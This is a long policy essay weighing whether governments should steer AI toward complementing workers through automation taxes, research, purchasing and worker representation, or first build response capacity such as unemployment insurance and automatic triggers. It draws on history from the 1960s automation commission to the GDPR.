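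If Congress could not change taxes on labour and capital, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo would add a tax of about 10% on automation. Firms would then replace people with a machine only if it cut the cost of the task by more than about 10%, and employment would rise by about 1.1%. The tax would apply only to machines in tasks that suit people relatively well. It would not cover a power loom, for example, but might cover a self-service till. In their main model, they find no reason for such a tax if labour and capital taxes are set optimally. When they also let companies choose what to invent, they find a reason to redirect innovation even with optimal taxes.

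A tax on computing power is much less targeted because it raises the cost of all AI. Simon Johnson has called it "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Two senators' proposals to deny immediate deductions to certain AI data centres would be similarly untargeted. The Tax Foundation criticises these proposals.

Public research would affect what developers can build. The federal government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would use some of that money to study how people and AI can work together. Some combinations of the two do better than either alone, but others do worse. Any developer could use the results of this research, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Cochrane accepts that governments have done well with some basic research, which makes funding it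 one of the least controversial forms of steering. Its reach is limited because companies hired almost 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Governments can also steer AI through what they buy. American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92% of school spending. A school district could ask for software that shows teachers what each pupil finds difficult, instead of software that reduces the need for teachers. About 10% of hospitals had electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced federal payments and penalties to encourage their use, and almost all had them within a decade. That is good evidence that payments can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can pick one that raises demand for staff.

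Worker representation can influence how employers use AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. A subsidy to the developer could not prevent an employer from turning the cleaners' assistant into a monitoring system, but a works council or union might. Workers also know a good deal about which tools threaten them. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

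The other proposals are further removed from AI design. Stricter competition law could make start-ups less dependent on selling to large AI companies. Stronger rights over training data would let workers object when an employer uses their work to train a replacement. Looser licensing would allow nurses with AI tools to do some of a doctor's tasks. Gans finds the whole list unobjectionable but sees no obvious link between any item and a bias in the market. This criticism is fair for general aims such as encouraging excellence, but less so for taxes and research, where the market failure is easy to identify.

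*Steering Technological Progress*, an earlier paper by Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), lists more direct measures. As quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), they range from nudges for entrepreneurs to taxes and subsidies on innovation. To use those taxes and subsidies well, officials would have to judge an invention before anyone had used it.

### Whether anyone can predict which AI helps workers

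Smith thinks such judgements are practically impossible. He points out in Noahpinion that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, and so could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within a few years. According to Smith, their hiring and pay boomed instead because AI complemented their skills. He expects a panel of experts to do no better and to end up "offering rewards and punishments essentially at random".

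Gans adds that the definition of pro-worker AI is contradictory. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower its price. Education does the same. Literate people were well paid when few others could read, but nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) agrees with Gans, and attributes the difficulty of prediction to the millions of decisions that businesses make about any new technology.

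The examples in Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson partly support the critics. Schneider Electric's AI assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time it takes to write a maintenance report. The three economists expect the assistant to raise wages, but they have no wage data, and they admit that it could also increase the number of people able to do the work. Their uncertainty about a tool already in use suggests that a government office could hardly be sure how one that doesn't exist yet would affect wages.

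Uncertainty also weakens the case for leaving AI alone. Smith suggests that the AI that companies are building now may already be highly complementary to workers, but he can't know this any better than Acemoglu can know the opposite. Some policy instruments for steering AI also require much less foresight than others.

| Instrument | What it changes | What officials would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
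| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Which machines firms buy | Nothing about particular technologies |
| Worker representation | How employers use AI | Very little, since workers can judge tools as they meet them |
| Public research | What developers know how to build | Which questions are worth studying |
| Public purchasing | Design and use in schools and hospitals | How a tool will affect staff, though they can test it first |
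| Tax on automation | Which tasks firms automate | Which tasks suit people better than machines |
| Subsidies or taxes on kinds of innovation | What developers invent | Whether an invention will complement workers |

Equal taxation requires good estimates of tax rates and of how people respond to them, but not predictions of what an invention will do, so Smith's objection hardly applies to it. His objection is strongest against subsidies for particular kinds of AI, which are closest to what most people would call "steering".

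Public purchasing falls between steering AI and responding to it. A health service could try an AI tool in 20 hospitals, compare their staffing and results with those of 20 others, and then decide whether to buy more. It would be relying on evidence instead of a forecast, but would have to repeat the trial as the technology changed.

### Who would steer, and what it could cost

In his repost of Smith, Brad DeLong wants to know who intends to steer AI, and toward what, before he agrees to any steering. Cochrane expects groups with political influence to do it. On the Cato Institute podcast, he said that governments mostly slow technology down to protect somebody, as when taxi firms lobby against Uber and Uber drivers then need protection from driverless cars. He also thinks China would not hold AI back if the United States did.

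Governments already influence technology through taxes, hospital budgets and professional licences, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem. But they can choose instruments that give officials less discretion. A legislature can make tax rates more equal without creating an office to approve some kinds of AI and reject others. Cochrane's warning applies more strongly to subsidies, and also to worker representation, because people who already have jobs may use their influence to keep others out.

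An agency tasked with promoting only pro-worker technology might well have opposed ride-hailing. Apps such as Uber removed the need to know a city's streets or own a taxi permit. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson calculate that the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers between 2000 and 2018. Many more people found work as drivers, and passengers benefited too. The three economists acknowledge these benefits but do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker. They say a technology can be good for society without meeting their definition.

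Steering can also lose some of the gains from automation. Axios describes the fear that early intervention against unknown risks could block transformative benefits. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson don't want to stop automation in general, and the 10% tax would block only the replacements that save the least. The Tax Foundation replies that this overlooks the useful work people do once a self-service till frees them from the checkout. The insurance clerk example counts that work, and the software still wastes $13,000 a year.

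The conclusion changes if AI becomes much cheaper. Suppose the software costs $10,000 a year instead of $48,000. The employer now saves $40,000 by replacing the clerk, and she still loses $15,000, so the economy gains $25,000. A rule that protected her job would prevent that gain. It would be better to let the employer automate and use part of the savings to compensate her. In this example, protecting the job stops making sense once the software costs less than the $35,000 her work would be worth elsewhere.

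### When compensation works better than steering

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a new version of their paper. In their model, an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, if labour makes up a large share of the cost of the goods concerned, and if it helps low-income workers. Steering towards such innovations, and away from those that displace workers, is worth more when the safety net is inefficient, because compensating displaced workers then costs more.

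As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall. Beyond a critical point, redistributing income works better than trying to keep wages up. Any remaining steering should then aim increasingly at human well-being instead of workers' productivity. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of *Steering Technological Progress* recommends steering in the short term while building new systems for the long term.

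This reasoning depends partly on how much jobs matter in themselves. In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek assumes that governments should want well-paid jobs for everyone who can work, either because jobs give people meaning or because large transfers are too difficult politically. Someone who thinks people could live well on transfers, and that voters would agree to pay for them, has less reason to support steering.

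The case for steering also depends on how soon AI can do most work by itself. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think that is a long way off. They expect AI to be more useful as an adviser than as a replacement, because a tool that works alone has to be almost flawless while an adviser does not. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable at working alone. They published it in February 2026, and by July Acemoglu was saying that AI's recent acceleration had surprised him.

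If AI improves slowly, governments have years to change taxes, fund research and test tools in hospitals. If it improves as fast as some forecasters expect, the period in which steering works best could end before these measures have much effect, and workers would then depend on compensation.

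## The case for building response capacity first

A government can compensate workers only if it notices that they need help and can pay them in time. McAfee wants governments to build that ability first and, at least for now, let companies and their customers decide the direction of AI. He argues at length against steering AI but hardly explains what governments should build instead.

### Why McAfee would not steer AI yet

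In The Geek Way, McAfee gives four reasons to build response capacity first: nobody knows what AI's effects will be, they may be mild, existing rules and institutions may be able to cope with them, and some early interventions may be bad ideas.

As evidence that the effects may be mild, McAfee points to rising numbers of software job advertisements, fairly low unemployment among younger workers, growing median incomes and faster hiring at firms that adopt AI. These are good reasons to doubt that a crisis has begun, but they are weaker evidence about the next ten years, when he expects AI to become radically more powerful. His third reason also fits poorly with his version of the statement, because nobody would need to build new capabilities if existing institutions were good enough.

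His example of a bad idea is the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. It attracted more than 2,000 initial signatures, and he wonders how many signatories still think a pause would have been wise. But a pause would have stopped AI development instead of redirecting it, so the letter is a poor test of steering.

*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* gives a closer example, the EU's data protection law of 2016. Legislators understood social media and online marketing fairly well by then and wanted to protect consumers, yet the law increased market concentration. Rules for AI could go wrong more easily because AI changes from month to month. The article also warns that politicians will respond to the statement's urgency, ignore its caveats and adopt whatever proposal is available, such as a moratorium on data centres. McAfee's version carries the same risk,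 because "capabilities" is as vague as "institutions".

John Cochrane objects to steering in principle. In a post on X that Axios quotes, he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine and said that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it". He told the Cato Institute that economists who identify a market failure should also show that a regulation would fix it, and should allow for the ways regulators fail.

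His best points are about how regulators fail. If companies needed approval to release a chatbot, he expects officials would first test what it says about disputed elections and other sensitive subjects, turning approval into censorship. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would also welcome rules that keep out cheaper rivals. Both are serious objections to licensing AI models, but neither applies to taxing labour and machines equally.

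Henderson accuses the signatories of "politician's logic", a joke from the British comedy *Yes Minister*: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. Like Cochrane, he fears government control mainly because it gives officials discretion.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* excerpts an earlier essay in which Cochrane argued against Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them has unforeseen consequences, so society urgently needs to pay more attention to new technology. But a new regulation also disrupts those relations, so uncertainty alone cannot settle whether to intervene. That decision depends more on which mistakes people could correct later.

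The best defence of permissionless innovation also rests on response capacity, because governments that can repair harms after they appear lose little by letting people experiment. Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of the principle usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without permission. McAfee has no such doubts. But permissionless innovation is easier to defend for jobs than for weapons, because a government can compensate, however imperfectly, an accountant who loses her job but not the victims of a bomb. Noah Smith makes a similar distinction, wanting action on security but perhaps none on the economy.

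### Preparing, waiting and the Collingridge dilemma

McAfee's advice to prepare is different from Cochrane's advice to wait and see. Cochrane expects people who lose their jobs to find others, as workers did after tractors and steam engines arrived, as long as governments don't make hiring risky. He says it costs $100,000 to dismiss a worker in Europe, which makes firms there reluctant to hire. He thinks the economy already has most of the response capacity it needs, and that officials should avoid damaging that capacity.

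The model of business investment in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) helps to separate the two positions. A firm considering AI can deploy it at once at a cost it will never recover, pay less for a pilot, or wait. Waiting keeps the firm's options open, but the firm learns nothing about using AI in its own work. A pilot also keeps its options open, and leaves it better able to use AI if it later decides to. The pilot is worth paying for only if it improves what the firm can do at that point.

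A government that builds response capacity does not commit itself to any kind of AI, but it will be able to do more once the effects are clearer. Cochrane's approach, by contrast, is like waiting.

A hypothetical example shows how waiting can be valuable. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a shock that would cost society 100 units, and steering costs 5 units and averts 30% of the loss, or 30 units. If the government steers now, it can expect to save 20% of 30, which is 6, for a net gain of 1. If it could first find out whether the shock was coming and steer only if it was, it would have a 20% chance of a net gain of 25 (30 minus the cost of 5), which is worth 5 on average, or 4 more than steering now.

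The advantage of waiting disappears if steering becomes less effective with time. If late steering averted only 10% of the loss, waiting would be worth 20% of 5, or 1, the same as acting at once. Below 10%, it would be better to steer now without knowing. Waiting also has no value if the government learns nothing in the meantime, so the case for waiting depends on good data.

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that it is hard to change. A hospital could decide today to buy software that supports junior staff. If it instead buys software that replaces them, closes its training programme and redesigns its wards around the software, switching in ten years would be expensive.

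In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) weigh waiting against acting now. Waiting lets governments aim their policies at problems that have already appeared. But collecting data and reaching political agreement take time. Much of the policy discussion about the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, came after the damage was entrenched. If most of the income from AI goes to wealthy owners of capital, they may also become powerful enough to block some policies.

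Rules also become entrenched. Winter and Bullock point out that governments struggle to change course once they commit to a form of regulation. Both sides therefore fear being stuck with an early mistake, which for McAfee would be a bad rule and for Acemoglu a kind of AI that displaces people.

The value of waiting can even be a reason to slow AI down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning about a technology by using it more widely and learning by letting time pass. In the paper's model, wider use is irreversible, and the company that controls the technology cares less about harm to society, or gains more from success, than everyone else. The best protection against bad outcomes in this model is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

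This cap does not have to be low, since a regulator could raise it quickly after good news. The result also depends on wider use being irreversible. A firm can cancel a software subscription in a day, but it may need years to rebuild a team it has dismissed. Even this form of steering needs some capacity first, because someone must keep adjusting the cap, which takes much the same data and expertise as responding to a shock.

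### What governments would have to build

McAfee does not list the capabilities he has in mind. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, head of public policy at the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, defines a capable institution as one with the legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and practical skill to achieve its goals.

Winter and Bullock offer a more detailed plan, which they call "radical optionality." They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals are designed for dangerous AI models, so they need some adapting to job losses. Response capacity for job losses would need at least five parts: timely data, skilled staff, legal authority, benefit systems that can grow quickly, and automatic triggers.

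A government needs timely data to notice a shock. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* pairs monitoring of AI's effects with help for people who must adapt. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits ought to be one of the fastest official signals, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that they have not risen with unemployment in 2026, partly because every state has its own rules.

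It would also help to know what AI can do before firms start using it. Watney thinks the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, could do its job properly for about $84 million a year. Winter and Bullock would require AI companies to report on their most advanced models. An earlier proposal, which the government abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Information about jobs would be harder to get, because thousands of employers would have to report how they use AI.

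Skilled staff take longer to acquire than data. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. If many people lost their jobs, it would be at least as important for unemployment offices to have enough staff to process claims, answer phones and maintain old computer systems.

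Officials also need legal authority that is ready before the shock and flexible enough to fit it. Winter and Bullock cite a 2024 California bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to change the threshold. An agency could have updated a regulation much faster, but with less democratic control.

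A law on job losses could go out of date in the same way if it named the occupations eligible for help. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab imagines governments believing Geoffrey Hinton's warning about radiologists and creating special subsidies for them, which radiologists turned out not to need. She would repair unemployment insurance instead, because it already exists in every state and covers people however they lost their jobs.

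The pandemic showed how badly that system copes with a sudden increase in claims. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) reports that nearly every state's computer system crashed when new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Criminals then flooded the new programmes with false claims, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. Congress had provided an extra $1 billion for administration shortly beforehand, but it came too late to help much.

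The programmes still paid $850 billion to 53 million people, an average of about $16,000 each. Evermore, of the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, considers them a remarkable success. But Congress halved the funding for repairs in 2023, and the Trump administration later took back money that states had already received.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments start a small, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, and expand it if AI causes large job losses. They think the cost might be modest even if AI proves harmless, because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers.

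Automatic triggers would let aid start without a new vote. Dynan and colleagues give the example of a law that would start an aid programme if unemployment stayed above a set level. Senator Bennet's office (2025) proposed improving the existing triggers for extra weeks of unemployment benefits and having the federal government pay the whole cost of those weeks instead of half. With a trigger, nobody has to prove that AI caused the job losses, which could avoid years of argument.

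However, a trigger's usefulness depends on the statistic it uses. The recent decline in youth hiring has been too small and gradual to set off a trigger based on national unemployment. Ordinary unemployment insurance would also exclude many of the affected young people because they were never hired, but Bennet's proposal includes an allowance for new entrants to the labour force.

### Comparing the two approaches with numbers

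The earlier example can include response capacity. The possible shock costs 100 and has a probability of 20%, so the expected loss is 20. Steering costs 5 and averts 30% of that loss, which is worth 6, so its net gain is 1. Response capacity costs 1 and averts 20% of the loss, which is worth 4, so it has a larger net gain of 3.

If the government does both, response capacity averts 20% of the 70 that remains after steering, or 14, which brings the total averted to 44% of the original loss. The table gives the net gain from each choice, including a case in which slow institutions avert only 5% of the loss they face.

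| | Probability 20% | Probability 20%, slow institutions | Probability 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Response capacity only | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Both | 2.8 | 0.7 | 11.6 |

If the probability of a shock is 20%, building response capacity alone is the best choice, but only by a small margin. Adding steering becomes worthwhile once the probability passes 21%, so two people who put it at 20% and 25% would choose different policies even if they agreed about everything else. At 40%, doing both is clearly best.

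If institutions respond slowly, response capacity has no net value and steering is the better choice. McAfee's case therefore depends less on AI than on whether governments can act quickly, which he does not discuss.

On these numbers, response capacity is also the safer investment when nobody knows the probability of a shock. On its own, it pays for itself if that probability is above 5%, while steering does so only above about 17%. Response capacity would also be useful in other crises. If there were an even chance of an ordinary recession costing 20, and response capacity averted a fifth of that loss, its expected benefit would rise by 2.

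But steering may not always cost 5. If taxing labour and machines equally cost only 2 and averted as much of the loss, steering would gain 4, more than response capacity would. Subsidies for particular kinds of AI might cost far more than 5 if officials chose badly. Asking whether steering in general should come before response capacity hides these differences.

### Can legislatures act in time?

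A reader who replied to McAfee in The Geek Way doubts that Congress would respond to AI quickly. The reader wrote that Congress has done nothing about social media's harm to children, although people have worried about it for well over a decade. The reader expects no federal action if governments wait until the effects of AI are clear.

Congress has taken some action, but its record mostly supports the reader's view, because agreement that children need protection has not been enough to produce a law quickly. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*), but left out a duty of care that senators regard as essential. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety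 Act*), so the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

Congress acted much faster in March 2020, when it created three new unemployment programmes within weeks of the first shutdowns. Millions of people had lost their jobs at once, and the cause was clear. A sudden wave of layoffs from AI might get a similar response. A slow fall in hiring, with economists disagreeing about the cause, is more like social media, on which Congress has been slower to act.

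Quick decisions also help less when the systems to carry them out are missing. In August 2020, after Congress had let the extra weekly payments expire, President Trump ordered a replacement paid from disaster funds. Evermore reports that the money ran out on 5 September, before even half of the states had started paying. When Congress renewed the other programmes in late December, hours before they were due to lapse, payments stopped again while states reprogrammed their computers.

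The same slowness is a problem for building response capacity. National commissions recommended repairs to unemployment insurance in 1980 and 1996, and Congress has still not made most of them. Legislators tend to ignore the system until unemployment is high, and then patch it. Building response capacity would require them to prepare for years before a crisis, which they have repeatedly failed to do.

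Watney recommends preparing for the moments when Congress acts. He notes that American policy often changes little for years and then a great deal at once, as it did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If experts have already drafted good bills and built relationships with legislators, Congress is less likely to pass whatever is available. Private donors can fund this work without waiting for Congress, but they can't replace a state's computer system.

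A slow legislature would also make steering harder. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A subsidy for one kind of AI would need frequent changes to keep up with the technology, and Congress would probably not make them. This is a reason to prefer policies that need only one vote, whether they steer AI, like equal taxes on labour and machines, or respond to its effects, like automatic triggers.

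### What disagreement remains

Building response capacity means building institutions and making rules in advance, such as an office that monitors job losses or a law that triggers extra benefits. If McAfee's "upstream governance" covers everything that governments set up before the effects are known, he also calls for some upstream governance in his version of the statement.

The organisers have also described their aims in terms close to McAfee's. In the headline of its press release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls for people to "prepare" for AI's economic transformation and does not mention steering. Anthropic, where Korinek is on leave, has published a policy framework that starts with modest measures and moves to stronger ones only if disruption grows. McAfee could accept much of that plan, depending on what the stronger measures were.

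The two sides still disagree about what the new institutions should be allowed to change. McAfee would let them help people and deal with harms, but would leave companies free to decide what to build. Acemoglu wants them to influence that decision. Watney, who quotes Winter and Bullock with approval, wants better-prepared agencies, but he also wants governments to use prizes, purchasing and research money to "steer market investments for the public interest".

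Building response capacity could also make steering more likely. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the objection that regulators who have new powers may look for reasons to use them. An agency that knows which AI tools replace workers has the information it would need to tax those tools. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information and hire experts are hard to abuse. Their answer would not reassure Cochrane, who expects interest groups to capture the politicians too. McAfee has less reason to object to capacity that might lead to steering, because he leaves room for steering later.

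McAfee does not say what would change his mind. One reader of Bullock's (2026) shorter article on radical optionality observed that building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it are separate decisions, and that the second is harder. Acemoglu thinks the time to steer has already come, and McAfee could make his own position easier to test by naming a figure, such as a rate of job loss or a fall in the labour share, at which he would agree.

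## What happened when earlier technologies were steered or left alone

Both sides cite history. McAfee treats a 2023 letter as a warning against early intervention, Cochrane points to nuclear power and genetically modified food, and Acemoglu has written about the weavers of the Industrial Revolution. Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, and hardly any involve a government trying to make a technology complement workers.

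### The automation scare of the 1960s

On 22 March 1964, a group of 26 academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, was mainly worried about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Its members thought cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity and need less and less human labour. Like the signatories of 2026, they stressed speed. Farming had taken centuries to replace hunting, and industry had spread in under 200 years, but they thought the effects of cybernation were visible almost at once.

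As evidence, they cited output per hour, which had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, and unemployment, which had stayed at 5.5% or higher. They estimated that the number of people who wanted work was twice the official count. They also calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 on its own. They expected private job creation to stop if machines also spread through services.

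The committee mainly asked for an adequate income for every family as a right. It also wanted at least $2 billion a year for public works, 100,000 more teachers trained annually, and planning agencies to collect data on the effects of automation. One proposal was a very strong form of steering, in which governments would use their licensing powers "to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation". But the committee did not want to hold back technology in general, and hoped planners would encourage it.

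A White House lawyer answered the letter. Johnson had proposed a national commission on automation two weeks before the memorandum, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964), so the commission was not a response to it. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

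The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (1966), in *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It reasoned that a technological revolution should show up in output per hour, which had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Excluding farming, annual growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. Technology was advancing faster, but the commission saw no sharp break with the past and expected none in the next ten years.

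The February 1966 report attributed high unemployment to weak demand. The economy had grown by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and by the report's calculation, another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising. Growth then picked up to more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts in 1964. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in May 1961 to 3.8% in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

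"The Triple Revolution" said it was proving impossible to raise demand fast enough to employ everyone. Within two years, that had turned out to be wrong. The paper had also warned that military spending was hiding the problem, so its defenders could have argued that the Vietnam War was creating some of the jobs. But unemployment had already fallen to about 5% by August 1964, before the war escalated.

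The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". That was true of the 1960s, when machines could do only a small part of what people did. It is less certain to hold if AI can do most tasks, including the new ones that growing demand creates. The commission also took displacement seriously. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out that coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years and called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope.

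Its members therefore asked for a great deal, including a guaranteed minimum income, government jobs for people who could not find other work, 14 years of free education, and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. They also wanted the government to use public housing projects as a first market for new building methods and to help any building trades that those methods destroyed.

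Politicians shelved the proposals amid economic shifts and political caution, according to a 2023 article on the history site Bunk. Johnson appointed another commission in 1968, and the following year it recommended a universal negative income tax that would have topped up the incomes of poor families, according to *Heineman Commission Proposal*. Congress never adopted it. Unemployment had fallen, which disproved the worst fears and probably also made the response seem less urgent. A government that waits for a frightening forecast before building the capacity to respond may lose interest as soon as the forecast looks wrong.

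### The letters of 2015 and 2023

In June 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee both signed MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*, along with 14 other economists, investors and technology leaders. They called the digital revolution "the best economic news on the planet", but noted that most American households had seen little or no income growth for over 20 years. In an email inviting support, Brynjolfsson said emerging technologies promised even greater effects on wealth and income in the coming decade (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015).

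The signatories refused to predict whether robots would take people's jobs because they thought the question wrongly assumed that people could not "alter or shape the effects of technological change on labor". However, most of their proposals would have changed the economy around the technology rather than the technology itself. They wanted better education and infrastructure, reforms to immigration and trade, more research, and a conversation about taxes and benefits. They asked business leaders to find ways of organising companies that created broad opportunity, but suggested no rule about what companies should build. McAfee could therefore sign in 2015 and refuse in 2026 without changing his mind. A month after the letter, he wrote in *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2015) that one of the letter's aims was to show that nobody should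 demonise or thwart technology.

The letter's request for research got the clearest response. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Brynjolfsson (2017) listed two White House reports on AI, four White House workshops, and 35 research projects at his own institute, but no new laws. One White House report recommended more training and a better safety net but not a basic income, according to Mike Brown's *White House*. It is hard to credit any of this to the letter, because many other people were worried about automation at the time.

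*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The signatories warned that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control. They did not say when a disaster might happen or forecast job losses. McAfee uses the letter as an example of a bad intervention, but the signatories also wanted response capacity in the form of "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic disruption, along with new regulators and public funding for safety research.

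More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for an AI pause within a year, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the leading companies kept training larger models. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) mocks the original fears by noting that humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3%. The signatories gave no date for the risk they warned of, so three uneventful years are not enough to show that it was small.

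Support for being able to slow AI down has grown inside AI companies since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees urged the US government to back an international framework for doing so (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The next month, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because of security concerns (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

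The government was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The change of mood does not show that a six-month training pause in 2023 would have made anyone safer.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Cochrane told the Cato Institute that vague fears had shut off nuclear power for a generation, leaving the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. Governments restricted the industry, but they had also created it. They developed reactors for weapons programmes and submarines, subsidised the first power stations, and in the United States limited what operators would have to pay after an accident.

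The United States tightened its nuclear safety rules in the 1970s, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But utilities had already begun cancelling orders because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. In France, a state-owned company built a series of similar reactors, which eventually supplied most of the country's electricity. Regulation probably explains part of the American decline, but the French case shows that nuclear power could grow under heavy state direction.

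Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better example for Cochrane, who says that Europe went without their benefits for a generation. The EU approved almost no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. American farmers adopted GM varieties on most of their maize and soybean land. Both groups of farmers had access to much the same science, so policy explains much of the difference, although many European shoppers and supermarkets also did not want GM food.

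European officials had little long-term evidence about GM crops when they stopped approving them. Most of the restrictions stayed even as evidence accumulated that approved GM foods were about as safe to eat as others. This supports McAfee's fear of being stuck with an early mistake. But the restrictions were meant to protect health and the environment, so they provide little evidence about policies to protect workers.

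### What the EU's data protection law did to competition

Economists have measured the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) much more closely. The regulation limits how firms collect and share personal data, and regulators can fine a firm up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for violations. Legislators passed it in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* claims that the GDPR increased market concentration, meaning that a few large companies gained market share.

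Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that websites hire for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. Many sites made changes similar to dropping small vendors and keeping Google. If a site with ten vendors drops three small ones and keeps Google, Google's share of its vendors rises from 10% to 14%.

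| Change since before enforcement | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | down 15% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17% | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25.3% | up 6.3% |

The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), has the same main results. The critics are right about the first weeks and about advertising, but the market-wide increase disappeared within about seven months.

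The short-run effect is almost certainly due to the law, because three quarters of the drop in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline. The later figures are harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, and without the law they might have used even more by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group, since the law applies to any site in the world that serves Europeans. They also counted business relationships, not prices, so they could not tell whether Google and Facebook used their stronger position to charge more.

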